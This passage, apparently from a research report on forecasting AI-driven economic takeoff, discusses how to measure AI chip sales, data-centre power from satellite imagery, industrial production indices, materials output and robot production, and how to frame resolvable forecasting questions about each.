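Growth rates from this database depend on the quantity and period measured. Emberson found in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing power had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Josh You found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of chips sold each quarter had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The newer figure leaves out 2023, when quarterly sales grew about sixfold. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant, and Epoch AI notes that they may reflect a lull between chip generations. By July 2026, Nvidia had begun shipping its next chip, Rubin, but had not yet recorded any revenue from it. Because of such lulls, it is better for forecasting questions to ask about a calendar year than a quarter.

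The total stock of AI chips is a poor measure for a question about a slump in sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put cumulative sales at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The database does not subtract retired chips, so the total would keep rising even if sales fell by 90%.

### Price, quantity and computing power

Revenue is the number of chips sold multiplied by their price, and total computing power is the number of chips multiplied by the computing power of each. The same rise in revenue can therefore correspond to very different changes in total computing power. The example below uses Nvidia prices close to Epoch AI's estimates and counts each B200, a Blackwell chip, as 2.5 H100s.

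| Case | Chips sold | Price per chip | Revenue | Computing power (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 1 million H100s | $25,000 | $25 billion | 1 million |
| Next year, higher prices | 1 million H100s | $37,500 | $37.5 billion | 1 million |
| Next year, more chips | 1.5 million H100s | $25,000 | $37.5 billion | 1.5 million |
| Next year, newer chips | 1 million B200s | $37,500 | $37.5 billion | 2.5 million |

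Revenue grows by 50% in every case, while growth in computing power ranges from zero to 150%. Even revenue and the number of chips together aren't enough to work out the growth in computing power, because both figures are the same whether sellers raise prices or switch to better chips. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* gives a real example for Google's AI chips, called TPUs. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments rose by about 65%, to 800,000 chips, but their combined computing power doubled.

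Even "number of chips" is ambiguous. Nvidia's chief executive spoke of six million Blackwell processors, counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately, while Epoch AI counts packages and gets three million. A question asking whether the number exceeded five million could defensibly have been resolved as either yes or no.

H100-equivalents are the best unit for a question about how much computing power AI companies can buy. Epoch AI calculates them from the number of operations a chip can perform per second on 8-bit numbers, which is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ for the H100. Nvidia's data sheets list twice that rate, which applies only when the chip can skip half the calculations, so the question should specify the lower figure. It should also specify how to count new chips that drop 8-bit arithmetic. One reasonable rule is to use half the chip's 4-bit rate, since speed usually doubles when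 precision halves.

A chip's usefulness depends on its memory and its communication with other chips, as well as its arithmetic speed. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses an index that takes account of all three. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If chipmakers keep shifting their effort towards memory, H100-equivalents will increasingly understate what the hardware can do. But switching to the new index in the middle of a question would be worse than keeping H100-equivalents, because the index's makers will probably have to adjust it as AI workloads change.

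For a question about physical growth, megawatts of installed computing equipment or numbers of advanced wafers are better measures than H100-equivalents, which can multiply without new factories when engineers improve a chip design. Epoch AI estimates how many advanced wafers go into AI chips, but in late 2026 the series covered only 2024 and 2025, so megawatts are the more practical choice.

### Measuring data centres from above

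Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how much computing it can hold. Most cooling units sit on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each unit from its type, its size and its fans, then calculates

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

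IT power is the electricity that servers and networking equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. Epoch AI calculates the power of the whole site by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others.

Images of a Google building in Omaha show seven cooling towers with two fans each, and the model calculates that these provide 210.5 MW of cooling. The cooling-water flow given in a permit converts to about 212 MW. Agreement this close is unusual. Across sites with some other evidence, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. Epoch AI thinks its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. It adjusted the model to fit some of the same reference values, so errors at new sites may be larger. Misidentifying the equipment can also cause large errors.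 At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first misidentified the type of cooler and got an implausible 1.5 GW for one building.

Permits and power connections provide separate checks. Operators need air-quality permits for diesel backup generators, which list the number and size of the generators. At many sites the backup can carry the full load, although the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup. Grid documents show how much power a utility has agreed to supply. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the local utility was supplying 150 MW in May 2025 and had a request for another 150 MW, according to the research company Cleanview. For one OpenAI site in Texas, figures from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147 MW. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* concludes that permits and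 company statements aren't reliable enough alone and that images can verify them independently. Its author had worked on Epoch AI's project, so this isn't an outside endorsement.

Epoch AI estimates a site's computing capacity by dividing its IT power by the power each chip needs, including the chip's share of the server's power, and multiplying by the chip's performance. If nobody has disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch infers them from the chips the owner was buying at the time. Any error in the chip sales database then carries over into the estimate for the site.

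#### Horinger and Colossus 2

In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) applied these methods to one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI servers. That left four buildings with enough cooling for 286 MW of IT power. They checked which of these were running by looking for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which appear when the blades move while the satellite is taking the picture.

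Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives lower figures for power. Only about 76% of the racks in the district reportedly hold equipment, which reduces the estimate for the four buildings to 216 MW. One of the buildings had not opened by November 2026, and excluding it leaves 170 MW. All three figures are reasonable answers to "how big is Horinger?", so a forecasting question has to specify cooling capacity, installed equipment or running equipment.

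Cottier and Bye estimate that the three open buildings at Horinger contain about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, each worth 0.76 H100s, and 8,000 older chips. The total is 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.11 million according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, so Horinger has about 7% as many. If that figure is right, the interval for Horinger corresponds to 3–13% of Colossus 2. Horinger is therefore far behind, though the estimate is too imprecise to show whether it grew by half in a year.

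The evidence for Colossus 2 is better because its owner has disclosed some numbers to investors. Images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough for about 200 MW, and the company reported about 210 MW for the first group of chips in its stock-market filing. How much larger Colossus 2 is than Horinger depends on the unit. It has 14 times as much computing power but only 5.6 times as much IT power, because its Nvidia chips deliver about 2.5 times as much computing per megawatt.

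These methods suit questions about a named site better than questions about the world. Epoch AI estimates that its data-centre database covers 46% of the world's AI computing, with a 90% interval of 30–79%. If researchers found enough existing sites to raise coverage to 60%, the database's total would rise by 30% without any new construction. The Federal Reserve treats the available figures for China as lower bounds because they are also incomplete. A question on total capacity should use chip sales instead, or fix a list of sites in advance.

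### Separating takeoff from a bubble

The build-up so far is large enough to fit either story. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at five of the largest technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Any spending above that level would have to come from savings or from outside investors, who can lose confidence quickly. But the chips do not seem to be idle. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. This is evidence against a bubble like the one around 2000, when telecoms companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed. It is weaker evidence that investors will recover their money,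 since demand could shrink if AI companies had to charge enough to cover their costs.

A takeoff could still follow a crash in chip sales. World chip sales fell by about a third in 2001, after the dot-com boom, while internet use kept growing. A fall in chip sales would be evidence against a slow takeoff in the next few years, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s.

Continued growth in chip sales becomes informative once it has lasted longer than an ordinary economy could pay for. Korinek and McKelvey's figures for the US in 2025 imply that a dollar bought about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. If that rate continues, the computing power sold each year can keep growing 2.5-fold only if spending grows about 1.9-fold. Spending would start at 1.4% of US GDP and pass 13%, roughly what the US now invests in physical capital of all kinds, in the second half of 2029. (This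 assumes the US pays for a fixed share of the world's AI chips.) Growth at the present rate until 2028 is therefore compatible with every view of takeoff, but if it lasted until 2031 it would be very hard to reconcile with no takeoff, unless chips became cheaper much faster.

If spending instead levelled off as a share of the economy, computing power sold would grow by perhaps 35–40% a year. Over the four years from 2027 to 2031, that would multiply annual sales by about 3.5, compared with 39 at the present rate. A threshold of 12 times the highest annual sales up to 2027 lies well between the two. Reaching it through higher spending would take roughly a tenth of US GDP, more than an ordinary technology boom is likely to reach. Much better chip designs could also produce a "yes", so the question needs to be paired with one about megawatts.

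This test works slowly, and it cannot show whether software took off first. Fab construction times could be a more direct sign that AI has changed physical production. Fabs now take two to four years to build, so one finished in two years would not be evidence of a change. If several advanced fabs went from breaking ground to volume production in less than a year, money alone probably wouldn't explain it, because chipmakers already have strong reasons to build quickly. If this happened before AGI, it would be good evidence for a slow takeoff. If it happened soon after AGI, it would show that the new AI could speed up construction, as people who believe in a fast takeoff expect. If fabs still took three years while machinery output was doubling, that would support the view that chipmaking is a bottleneck.

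Data-centre construction times are less informative. Colossus 2 had its first chips running less than eight months after land clearing began, by using an existing building and gas turbines just across the state border. Horinger took 20 months to open its first building. Much of that difference comes from the starting point and the power supply, so a new record of six months could happen without advanced AI. The median time for gigawatt-scale sites built on empty land would be a better measure. A fall in that median from around two years to under six months would be hard to explain by ordinary means.

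No agency publishes construction times for fabs, so a question about them has to define the start and end points. Satellite images can show when foundation work began. Companies decide for themselves what counts as "volume production", and one with subsidies at stake may announce it early. A safer end point is the first quarter in which the owner reports at least a set number of wafers from the plant, with the question annulled if too few owners publish that figure.

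## Industrial output, materials and machinery

Chips and data centres could boom for several years under any view of takeoff, so it is more informative to see whether the rest of industry speeds up too. Statisticians count some products, such as steel and cement, in tonnes. For industry as a whole, they compile an index of industrial production, which combines many products into one number and equals 100 in a base year. The index covers nearly all of industry but depends on prices and assumptions about productivity. Tonnages are easier to interpret, though each tonnage figure covers only one material.

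### How an index can surge without more material

The best-documented index comes from the US Federal Reserve and covers manufacturing, mining, and electricity and gas supply. Adding up sales would count steel once at the mill and again inside a car, so the Fed weights each industry by its value added, meaning the value of its output minus the cost of its materials. In an example from the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production Explanatory Notes*, vehicles and parts have a weight of about 5%, so a 10% rise in their output adds half a percentage point to the total. In full, the index grows from one month to the next by a factor of

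√[(ΣI₁p₀ / ΣI₀p₀) × (ΣI₁p₁ / ΣI₀p₁)]

where I is an industry's output, p is its value added per unit of output, and 0 and 1 stand for the earlier and later month.

Steel output can be measured in tonnes, but a computer's weight is a poor measure of its value. For semiconductors, the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production Methodology* describes dividing the value of production by a price index. If chips become three times as good at the same price, and the price index fully reflects this, measured output triples.

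Suppose a country has only two industries, and its chips improve in this way over a year:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Steel | 100 million tonnes | 100 million tonnes |
| Chips | 10 million | 10 million |
| Measured chip output (year 1 = 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Value added in steel | $80 billion | $80 billion |
| Value added in chips | $20 billion | $20 billion |

With the first year's weights, output rises 1.40-fold (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3). With the second year's weights, it rises 1.15-fold, because a unit of chip output is now worth only a third as much. The formula takes the geometric mean of the two, so industrial production rises by 27% although the country makes no more steel or chips than before. Steel output would have to grow by 34% to raise the index as much. If chips kept improving at this pace, the index would double in just under three years.

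A milder version of this is happening in the US. According to the October release of the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), semiconductor output grew by 19.9% in the year to September 2026, while primary metals grew by 1.3% and manufacturing as a whole by 1.1%. Excluding computers, communications equipment and semiconductors, manufacturing grew by 0.7%. These high-tech products make up about 2% of the total index, so even a tripling of their measured output would raise it by only about 3%. That could decide a question with a 5% threshold, but not one with a 15% threshold. Electronics matter more in some Asian economies. Xinhua's *Thailand's industrial output up 2.05 pct in September* (2026) reports that Thai industrial output rose by 2.05% over the same year, led by electronics, while output of vehicles, plastics and refined petroleum fell.

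### Automation can make output look smaller

About 44% of the US industrial production index, by value added, is estimated from production workers' hours. The Fed multiplies these hours by an estimate of output per hour. Suppose a factory replaces half its workers with robots and doubles its output. Until the Fed updates its productivity estimate, the index will show the factory's output falling by half, to a quarter of its true new level.

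The Fed can adjust its estimates during the year if it notices such a change, and business surveys eventually correct them. But the Fed didn't add the survey data for 2023 and 2024 until November 2026. The problem is also spreading to products that matter for an industrial explosion. Trade associations stopped publishing data on bearings and gears, which go into most machines, so the Fed now estimates both only from hours worked (Federal Reserve, 2026). It had already made the same change for copper refining and rolling. If US machinery output seems flat while machinery makers are cutting staff and using more electricity, the index is probably wrong.

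Ordinary revisions are smaller. From 1994 to 2022, survey data changed the growth rate for a given year by 0.9 percentage points on average and 1.9 at most. Growth in those years peaked at 6.4%, so a threshold of 10% in one year is well outside both normal growth and normal revisions.

The start date can matter a great deal for questions with low thresholds. The Federal Reserve's 2026 revision cut growth in US industrial output since January 2025 from 3.3% to 1.9%, according to Chinn (2026) in *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*. But the same revision left growth since the end of 2022 unchanged at 3.6%, because it moved some of the growth into earlier years. The 2025 revision reduced a reported rise of 2.2% since February 2020 to roughly zero, according to The Deep Dive's *Five Years Of “Growth” Vanish In Federal Reserve Benchmark Data Reset*.

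### World and Chinese indices

The UN Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) and the IMF both combine national indices into a world total. The IMF's total covers 118 economies and rose by 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026 (Gweder and Silungwe 2026, *Global Industrial Production Picked Up in 2026Q1*). UNIDO's grew by 4% in the year to the second quarter of 2025, according to The Brazilian Report's *Brazilian manufacturing drops 30 spots in global production ranking*. UNIDO's report on the second quarter of 2024 came out that September, which is the usual delay, according to its *Publications* page.

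China's statistics bureau publishes monthly figures for industrial value added, which cover only firms with annual revenue of at least 20 million yuan, or about $3 million (Business Today, *China’s Industrial Sector Maintains Steady Growth, Expanding 5.4% In 1H*, 2026). Tao and Chu (2026) report the latest growth rate in *China’s value-added industrial output rises 5.3% in first three quarters*. The bureau publishes no revision record comparable to the Fed's.

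| Index | Recent growth | First figure |
|---|---|---|
| US industrial production | 2.2% in the year to September 2026 (before revision) | about 15 days after the month |
| China's industrial value added | 5.3% in the first three quarters of 2026 | usually the middle of the next month |
| World manufacturing (UNIDO) | 4% in the year to the second quarter of 2025 | about 11 weeks after the quarter |
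| World industrial production (IMF) | 0.5% in the first quarter of 2026 | just over three months after the quarter |

China accounts for about 30% of world manufacturing, so one extra percentage point of Chinese growth adds about 0.3 points to the world figure. Questions need to specify whether they refer to gross output or value added. UNIDO's *World Manufacturing Production* (2019) warns that its quarterly indices track gross output, while annual growth rates generally refer to value added.

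A question about industrial output needs a previous-peak test, because a rebound from a slump can look like a takeoff. World manufacturing output fell by 11.4% in the year to the second quarter of 2020, then grew by 18.2% in the following year, according to UNIDO's *World Manufacturing Production* (2021). Growth over the two years was 4.7%.

Even record output may come from existing factories. Chinese industry used 73.0% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Industrial Capacity Utilization Rate in the Second Quarter of 2026* (2026), and US industry used 76.8% in October. If both reached 85%, roughly the US peak of the late 1980s, output would rise by 16% in China and 11% in the US without new factories.

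### Steel, cement and metals

Measuring output in tonnes avoids the problems with prices and worker hours, but about half of each world total depends on Chinese reporting. The figures below are approximate.

| Material | World output in 2024 | Growth in 2024 | China's share | Main world source and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude steel | 1,880 million tonnes | −1% | 53% | World Steel Association, monthly, after 3–4 weeks |
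| Cement | 4,000 million tonnes | down a few per cent | just under half | US Geological Survey, annual, early the next year |
| Refined copper | 27–28 million tonnes | 4% | 45% | International Copper Study Group, monthly, after about two months |
| Primary aluminium | 73 million tonnes | 3% | 60% | International Aluminium Institute, monthly, after about three weeks |

All four publishers revise recent figures when late data arrives from countries, but gaps in coverage can matter more. For example, in 2017 China shut down small, illegal steel furnaces whose output had mostly gone unrecorded. Legal mills took over many of their customers, so official production grew faster than actual production.

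Roughly half the world's steel goes into buildings and infrastructure, so a surge in steel output may mean only that a country is building more housing. Government stimulus may also cause a surge. Chinese steel output grew by about 13% in 2009 as the government spent heavily to counter the financial crisis, while output in the rest of the world fell by about a fifth.

Steady steel output can also be misleading. Chinese developers started about 2.3 billion square metres of new floor space in 2019 but 0.74 billion in 2024. Cement output fell by more than a fifth over the same period, yet steel output hardly changed, because manufacturers and foreign customers bought the steel that builders no longer needed. An economy could likewise shift a lot of steel from apartment blocks to machine tools without changing total output.

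Copper and aluminium are more closely tied to the electrical side of an industrial explosion, but each can replace the other in power cables, so a question about copper alone could resolve "no" just because copper had become expensive.

### Why machinery should move before energy

In an industrial explosion, machinery output should rise well before energy use, as it does in Binder's model. The basic reason is simple arithmetic. If a country's stock of machines K grows at a rate g and a share δ of it wears out each year, its factories have to produce

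M = (g + δ)K

machines a year. With growth of 3% and wear of 10%, that is 13% of the stock. If firms want the stock to grow by 10% a year instead, production has to rise to 20% of the stock, an increase of 54%. The stock, and roughly the electricity it uses, would then be growing only seven percentage points faster than before. For growth of 26% a year, machinery output would have to rise 2.8-fold almost at once. Orders rise earlier still, because toolmakers often need months to build and deliver a machine.

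Small slowdowns have equally large effects. If firms let the stock shrink by 2% a year, machinery output falls by 38%. An extreme example is Japan's machine-tool orders, which fell by 68% in 2009 and rose by 138% in 2010, but were still below their 2008 level. In 2024 they came to about ¥1.49 trillion, almost the same as in 2023 and 18% below the 2018 record. The industry association publishes each month's orders around the 10th of the next month. Japanese orders can also fall without any fall in investment if customers switch to Chinese toolmakers.

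According to the October release, US machinery output grew by 6.9% over the year to September 2026, much faster than manufacturing as a whole. This growth may be a recovery rather than the early sign expected in a slow takeoff, because machinery output fell in 2023 and 2024, and the quarterly growth rates in the same release imply that it had only just returned to its level at the end of 2022. The November revision more than halved the estimated growth since 2022 in business equipment, a broader category. EU machinery output grew by 3.3% in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *EU industrial output rebounds in 2025 after consecutive years of decline* (2026), but this annual figure was not published until August 2026.

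### China's boom as a benchmark

China's expansion in the 2000s is the obvious benchmark for a takeoff because it was the largest industrial boom of recent decades and happened without advanced AI.

| China | 2000 | 2010 | Average growth | Fastest doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude steel | 129 million tonnes | 639 million tonnes | 17% a year | just over 3 years |
| Cement | 600 million tonnes | 1,880 million tonnes | 12% a year | just under 6 years |
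| Electricity generation | 1,360 TWh | 4,210 TWh | 12% a year | about 5 years |

Chinese steel output more than doubled between 2001 and 2005, so a four-year doubling of one material in one developing country, though it meets the threshold in Christiano's test, is not enough to show a takeoff. World totals are less likely to double that quickly. Even in the fastest five years of the boom, from 2002 to 2007, world steel output grew by about 8% a year, or by half in total.

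The second doubling is more informative than the first. China's electricity generation doubled between 2002 and 2007 but took until 2017 to double again, and its steel output has not doubled since 2012. Ordinary industrialisation slows once a country has built most of its cities and roads. In Binder's model, the first doubling of electricity takes about as long as China's did, but the second takes about two years. Two doublings in a row, with the second clearly faster, would be much stronger evidence of a takeoff than one doubling at China's speed.

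### How long it takes to build

Construction time deserves attention as well as output, because it limits how fast an economy can grow. Suppose capital would grow at a rate r if new plants started work as soon as someone paid for them. If they take L years to build, the capital that comes into use today was paid for by the smaller economy of L years ago. The growth rate g then satisfies

g = r e^(−gL)

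With r = 0.6, output doubles in 1.2 years if there is no construction delay, 1.5 years if plants take six months to build, 2.2 years if they take two years, and 3.3 years if they take five. Better machines can't fully make up for slow construction. With a two-year delay, output still takes 1.2 years to double even if r more than triples to 2.

Large factories typically take one to two years from groundbreaking to operation, though chip plants take longer. Tesla's Shanghai factory was unusually fast. It broke ground in January 2019 and built its first cars before the end of that year. Tesla's factory near Berlin took about two years. Construction time for power plants depends mostly on the technology. Developers can often build a large solar farm in about a year. Chinese nuclear reactors usually take five or six years, and the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in the US state of Georgia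 each took around ten.

A question about construction times should compare plants of the same type in the same country. Otherwise, a shift from nuclear to solar power would look like faster building. The International Atomic Energy Agency records when construction of each reactor began and when the reactor first supplied the grid, but too few new reactors are built to give an early signal. No agency keeps a similar record for factories, so the question writer would have to define a list, such as all car and battery plants above a certain size.

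Grouping plants by the year construction started is also safer than grouping them by the year they opened. In a boom, the quickest new projects finish first, so the average build time for newly opened plants falls even if nobody is building any faster. A median build time below six months for large factories started in a given year would suggest a real change in how people build, as long as the list included unfinished factories. The median would be known within a year or so, since only half the factories need to have opened.

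### Which series to use

World machinery output is the best choice for a question about an industrial explosion, and UNIDO reports growth by industry. The question could be whether output will reach 50% above its previous peak within three years, which would be far beyond an ordinary upswing. Countries that estimate output from worker hours could miss some of the growth if it comes from automation, so a "no" would be less informative than a "yes".

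World crude steel production is a good complement because it doesn't depend on prices or hours worked. The threshold has to be higher than the growth during China's boom, for example 1.75 times the previous peak within five years. A separate question on steel production outside China would show whether the growth was just another Chinese building boom.

US manufacturing excluding high-tech products is a more useful measure than total industrial production for a question that resolves every year. It leaves out chips, which can push up the index, and electricity and gas supply, which depend on the weather. In October 2026, total US industrial production fell by 0.4% while manufacturing rose by 0.3%, according to Times of Oman's *US industrial production declines 0.4 pc in October* (2026).

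Cement and floor space mostly track local property markets. Copper and aluminium are too easy to substitute for each other. Machine-tool orders are too volatile to resolve a question on, but they are still worth checking every month.

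## Robots

Robots should be one of the most direct indicators of an industrial explosion, but hardly any published figures show how much work they do. The category is also broad, including welding arms, vacuum cleaners and two-legged machines that greet shoppers.

### What counts as a robot

The main source on robots is the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association. It uses the definition of an industrial robot from the international standards body ISO: an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes" (IFR, *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application*, 2026). In practice this usually means a factory arm that engineers can set to a different job. According to *World Robotics 2025* (Müller, 2025), the definition excludes arms that a person steers by joystick, and the IFR also leaves out most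 machines built for a single task, such as placing components on circuit boards, so a highly automated factory can contain few robots by the IFR's count.

Service robots work outside industrial production, such as by cleaning floors or moving goods around a warehouse. Quadrupeds have four legs and are used mainly for inspection and security. Humanoids have a roughly human shape.

The figures below for industrial and service robots come from the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* and an IFR press release published by LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The quadruped estimate comes from *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI by Denain and Rivière (2026). The humanoid figure comes from the market research firm Counterpoint, as reported in DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026).

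| Type | What the figure measures | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots | installations, or shipments if a supplier has only those | just over 600,000 in 2025 |
| Professional service robots | sales and rental fleets of a sample of suppliers | almost 250,000 in 2025 |
| Consumer service robots | sales of a sample of suppliers | 34.2 million in 2025 |
| Quadrupeds | estimated production | 81,000 in 2025 |
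| Humanoids | estimated shipments | over 38,000 in the first nine months of 2026 |
| Driverless cars | trips and miles reported by operators | no world total |

None of these figures measures how many robots are in use. A shipped robot may still be in a warehouse or with the company that will install it on a production line.

The IFR estimates that 5 million robots were in operation at the end of 2025, up 9% in a year. For every country except Japan, it adds up the last 12 years of installations and assumes that each robot stops work after exactly 12 years. Müller mentions a study from 2000 that suggested 15 years, and expects some of today's cheap robots to last less than five. With the same installation figures, a 15-year life would give a stock of about 5.5 million and a five-year life about 2.8 million. In a takeoff, firms might also scrap working robots early to replace them with better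 ones. Annual installations are therefore a safer basis for a question than the stock.

### Industrial robots and China

Factories installed 11% more robots in 2025 than in 2024, when the total was 542,000. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, up from 295,000 in 2024, according to The Robot Report. The rest of the world installed about 247,000 in both years, so nearly all the growth was in China. Installations rose by 12% in the US but fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany.

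China's metal and machinery firms installed 78,700 robots, 44% more than in 2024, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). These industries would lead an industrial explosion, so their figures are worth watching. But Chinese carmakers also installed 38% more robots in the same year, so the rise looks more like a general upswing in investment.

The IFR expects 655,000 robot installations worldwide in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. Its forecast for 2025, 575,000, was about 5% too low. These forecasts assume that the long-term trend continues, so they are a reasonable baseline for a world without takeoff. Installations of 1.2 million in 2029 would be twice the 2025 level and about 50% above the forecast. A threshold for single-year growth has to allow for recoveries, since installations rose by about 31% in 2021 after the pandemic.

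Nearly all the world's industrial robot suppliers report to the IFR, directly or through national associations. The IFR collects the data between January and May and publishes the results in late September. The headline totals are free, but the full database costs €2,500, so a question should rely on a number from the press release if possible.

The service robot figures are much weaker. They cover 238 suppliers, the sample changes every year, and the IFR doesn't scale the results up to the whole industry. It strongly discourages comparing editions, since sales could appear to double just because a large manufacturer had started answering the survey.

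### How fast production could grow

Denain and Rivière estimate how many robots of each type factories made in 2025 and how quickly production had been doubling.

| Type | Production in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

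Together these come to about 50 million robots, but nearly 99% are drones and wheeled robots, which are mostly vacuum cleaners. If production of both arms and humanoids doubled, the total would rise by only about 1%. A forecasting question that doesn't specify a type of robot would therefore mainly measure the production of vacuum cleaners.

The doubling time for humanoids reflects a very small base. Continuing the trends to 2031 would give about 75 million humanoids and 24 million quadrupeds, although factories made five times as many quadrupeds as humanoids in 2025. Denain and Rivière consider the humanoid trend anomalous, since most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or marketing.

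The study then describes a scenario in which robots become able to do most manual tasks. This causes an enormous jump in demand at the end of 2027, and money is no longer a constraint.

Past emergencies offer one way to estimate the result. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it, or 2.2 times as fast. For Soviet tanks, the ratio was 1.4. Denain and Rivière apply this range of 1.4 to 2.2 to robots. Quadruped production now grows about 2.3-fold a year, so it would grow between 3.2-fold and 5.1-fold a year, doubling about every five to seven months. For humanoids, they assume production of 200,000 a year at the end of 2027 and estimate 10–30 million a year three years later. The range leaves out some of their own cases. US synthetic rubber production went from no growth to 4.65-fold growth a year, while growth in small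 military drones sped up by a factor of only 1.2 after the invasion of Ukraine.

Their other method is to find the part that would run out first. This is the reducer, a precision gearbox that turns a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement at a joint. The basic humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers and four cycloidal ones. The world makes about 3 million and 2 million a year, respectively, enough for 500,000 humanoids if no one else bought any. Torque sensors would be the next limit, at 1.25 million humanoids, while cameras, bearings and batteries are plentiful. Reducers are much easier to make than chips, so Denain and Rivière expect output to quadruple by 2030 even without a jump in demand, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one. New factories would take at least six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, so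 firms would spend much of 2028 building them.

Combining the two methods, they give these annual production rates for humanoids at the end of 2030:

| Humanoids per year | Assessment |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and factories open on time |
| over 15 million | would need things to go unusually well, and probably robots with simple hands |

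These figures depend on the jump in demand, so they are not a forecast of what will happen by 2030. They also assume that ordinary human managers and workers run the expansion. The study does not include robots building robots, which Binder's model does. The study is most useful for the first few years after robots become capable, before that feedback matters much.

### Humanoid shipments in 2026

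Nobody has an authoritative count of humanoids. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three estimates for the first half of 2026. Gasgoo's *IDC* (2026) gives a fourth, from the market research firm IDC. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) gives the highest.

| Who counted | Shipments, January–June 2026 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
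| Smart Analytics Global, a research firm | 19,100 | world |
| Counterpoint, a research firm | over 22,000 | world |
| IDC, a research firm | nearly 25,000 | world |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 | Chinese companies |
| Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100 | over 40,000 | China |

The three research firms' figures are within about 15% of Counterpoint's. The two Chinese industry bodies give far higher figures, and they have an interest in making the industry look large. They may also count machines that the research firms exclude.

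Growth rates are even less certain than levels. China Money Network's *China's Dominance in Humanoid Robot Shipments Propels Global Scale-Up* (2026) cites growth from the first half of 2025 of 432% according to IDC and 272% according to Smart Analytics Global. These rates imply that the two firms' counts for early 2025 differed by only about 400 robots (roughly 4,700 and 5,100).

Counterpoint's count is probably the best to use for 2026, because it is the most recent and lies between the other two firms' figures. Counterpoint counted over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter. If the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about 54,000.

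The definition can matter more than the choice of firm. The IFR puts sales in 2025 at about 7,000, less than half Denain and Rivière's production estimate, because it counts only humanoids taller than 140 cm that are meant for commercial work beyond research and entertainment. One of the best-known models, the G1 from the Chinese company Unitree, is about 130 cm tall and so falls below the cutoff. A company could move its robots into or out of such a count by changing their height.

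"China's share" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to supply or demand. Smart Analytics Global says that Chinese companies made over 97% of the humanoids shipped and that buyers in China accounted for over 85% of demand. IDC's figure for China is 77.9%. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) describes this as units that China shipped, but Gasgoo seems to treat the same units as the domestic market.

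Companies' own numbers need more caution. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot has announced its 15,000th "embodied AI robot", a category that can include machines other than humanoids. Production targets are even less reliable. Denain and Rivière estimate that a factory owned by the American company Agility makes 150–500 humanoids a year, far below its stated target of 10,000. Audited sales figures are much more reliable, and more should become available as companies such as Unitree list on stock exchanges.

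Even an accurate sales figure doesn't show that the robots are useful. The Committee of 100 says the industry has moved past small trials into routine use, but *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) describes robots on trial factory lines. DIGITIMES reports that most of the recent growth came from shops, theme parks and public venues. According to the IFR, most current uses are specialised and often need a person to operate the robot remotely. The operator may be in another city, but the job still needs a human worker. The growth in sales is therefore weak evidence for a slow takeoff, even though the slow-takeoff view predicts rapid growth in robots before AGI.

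### When humanoids would matter

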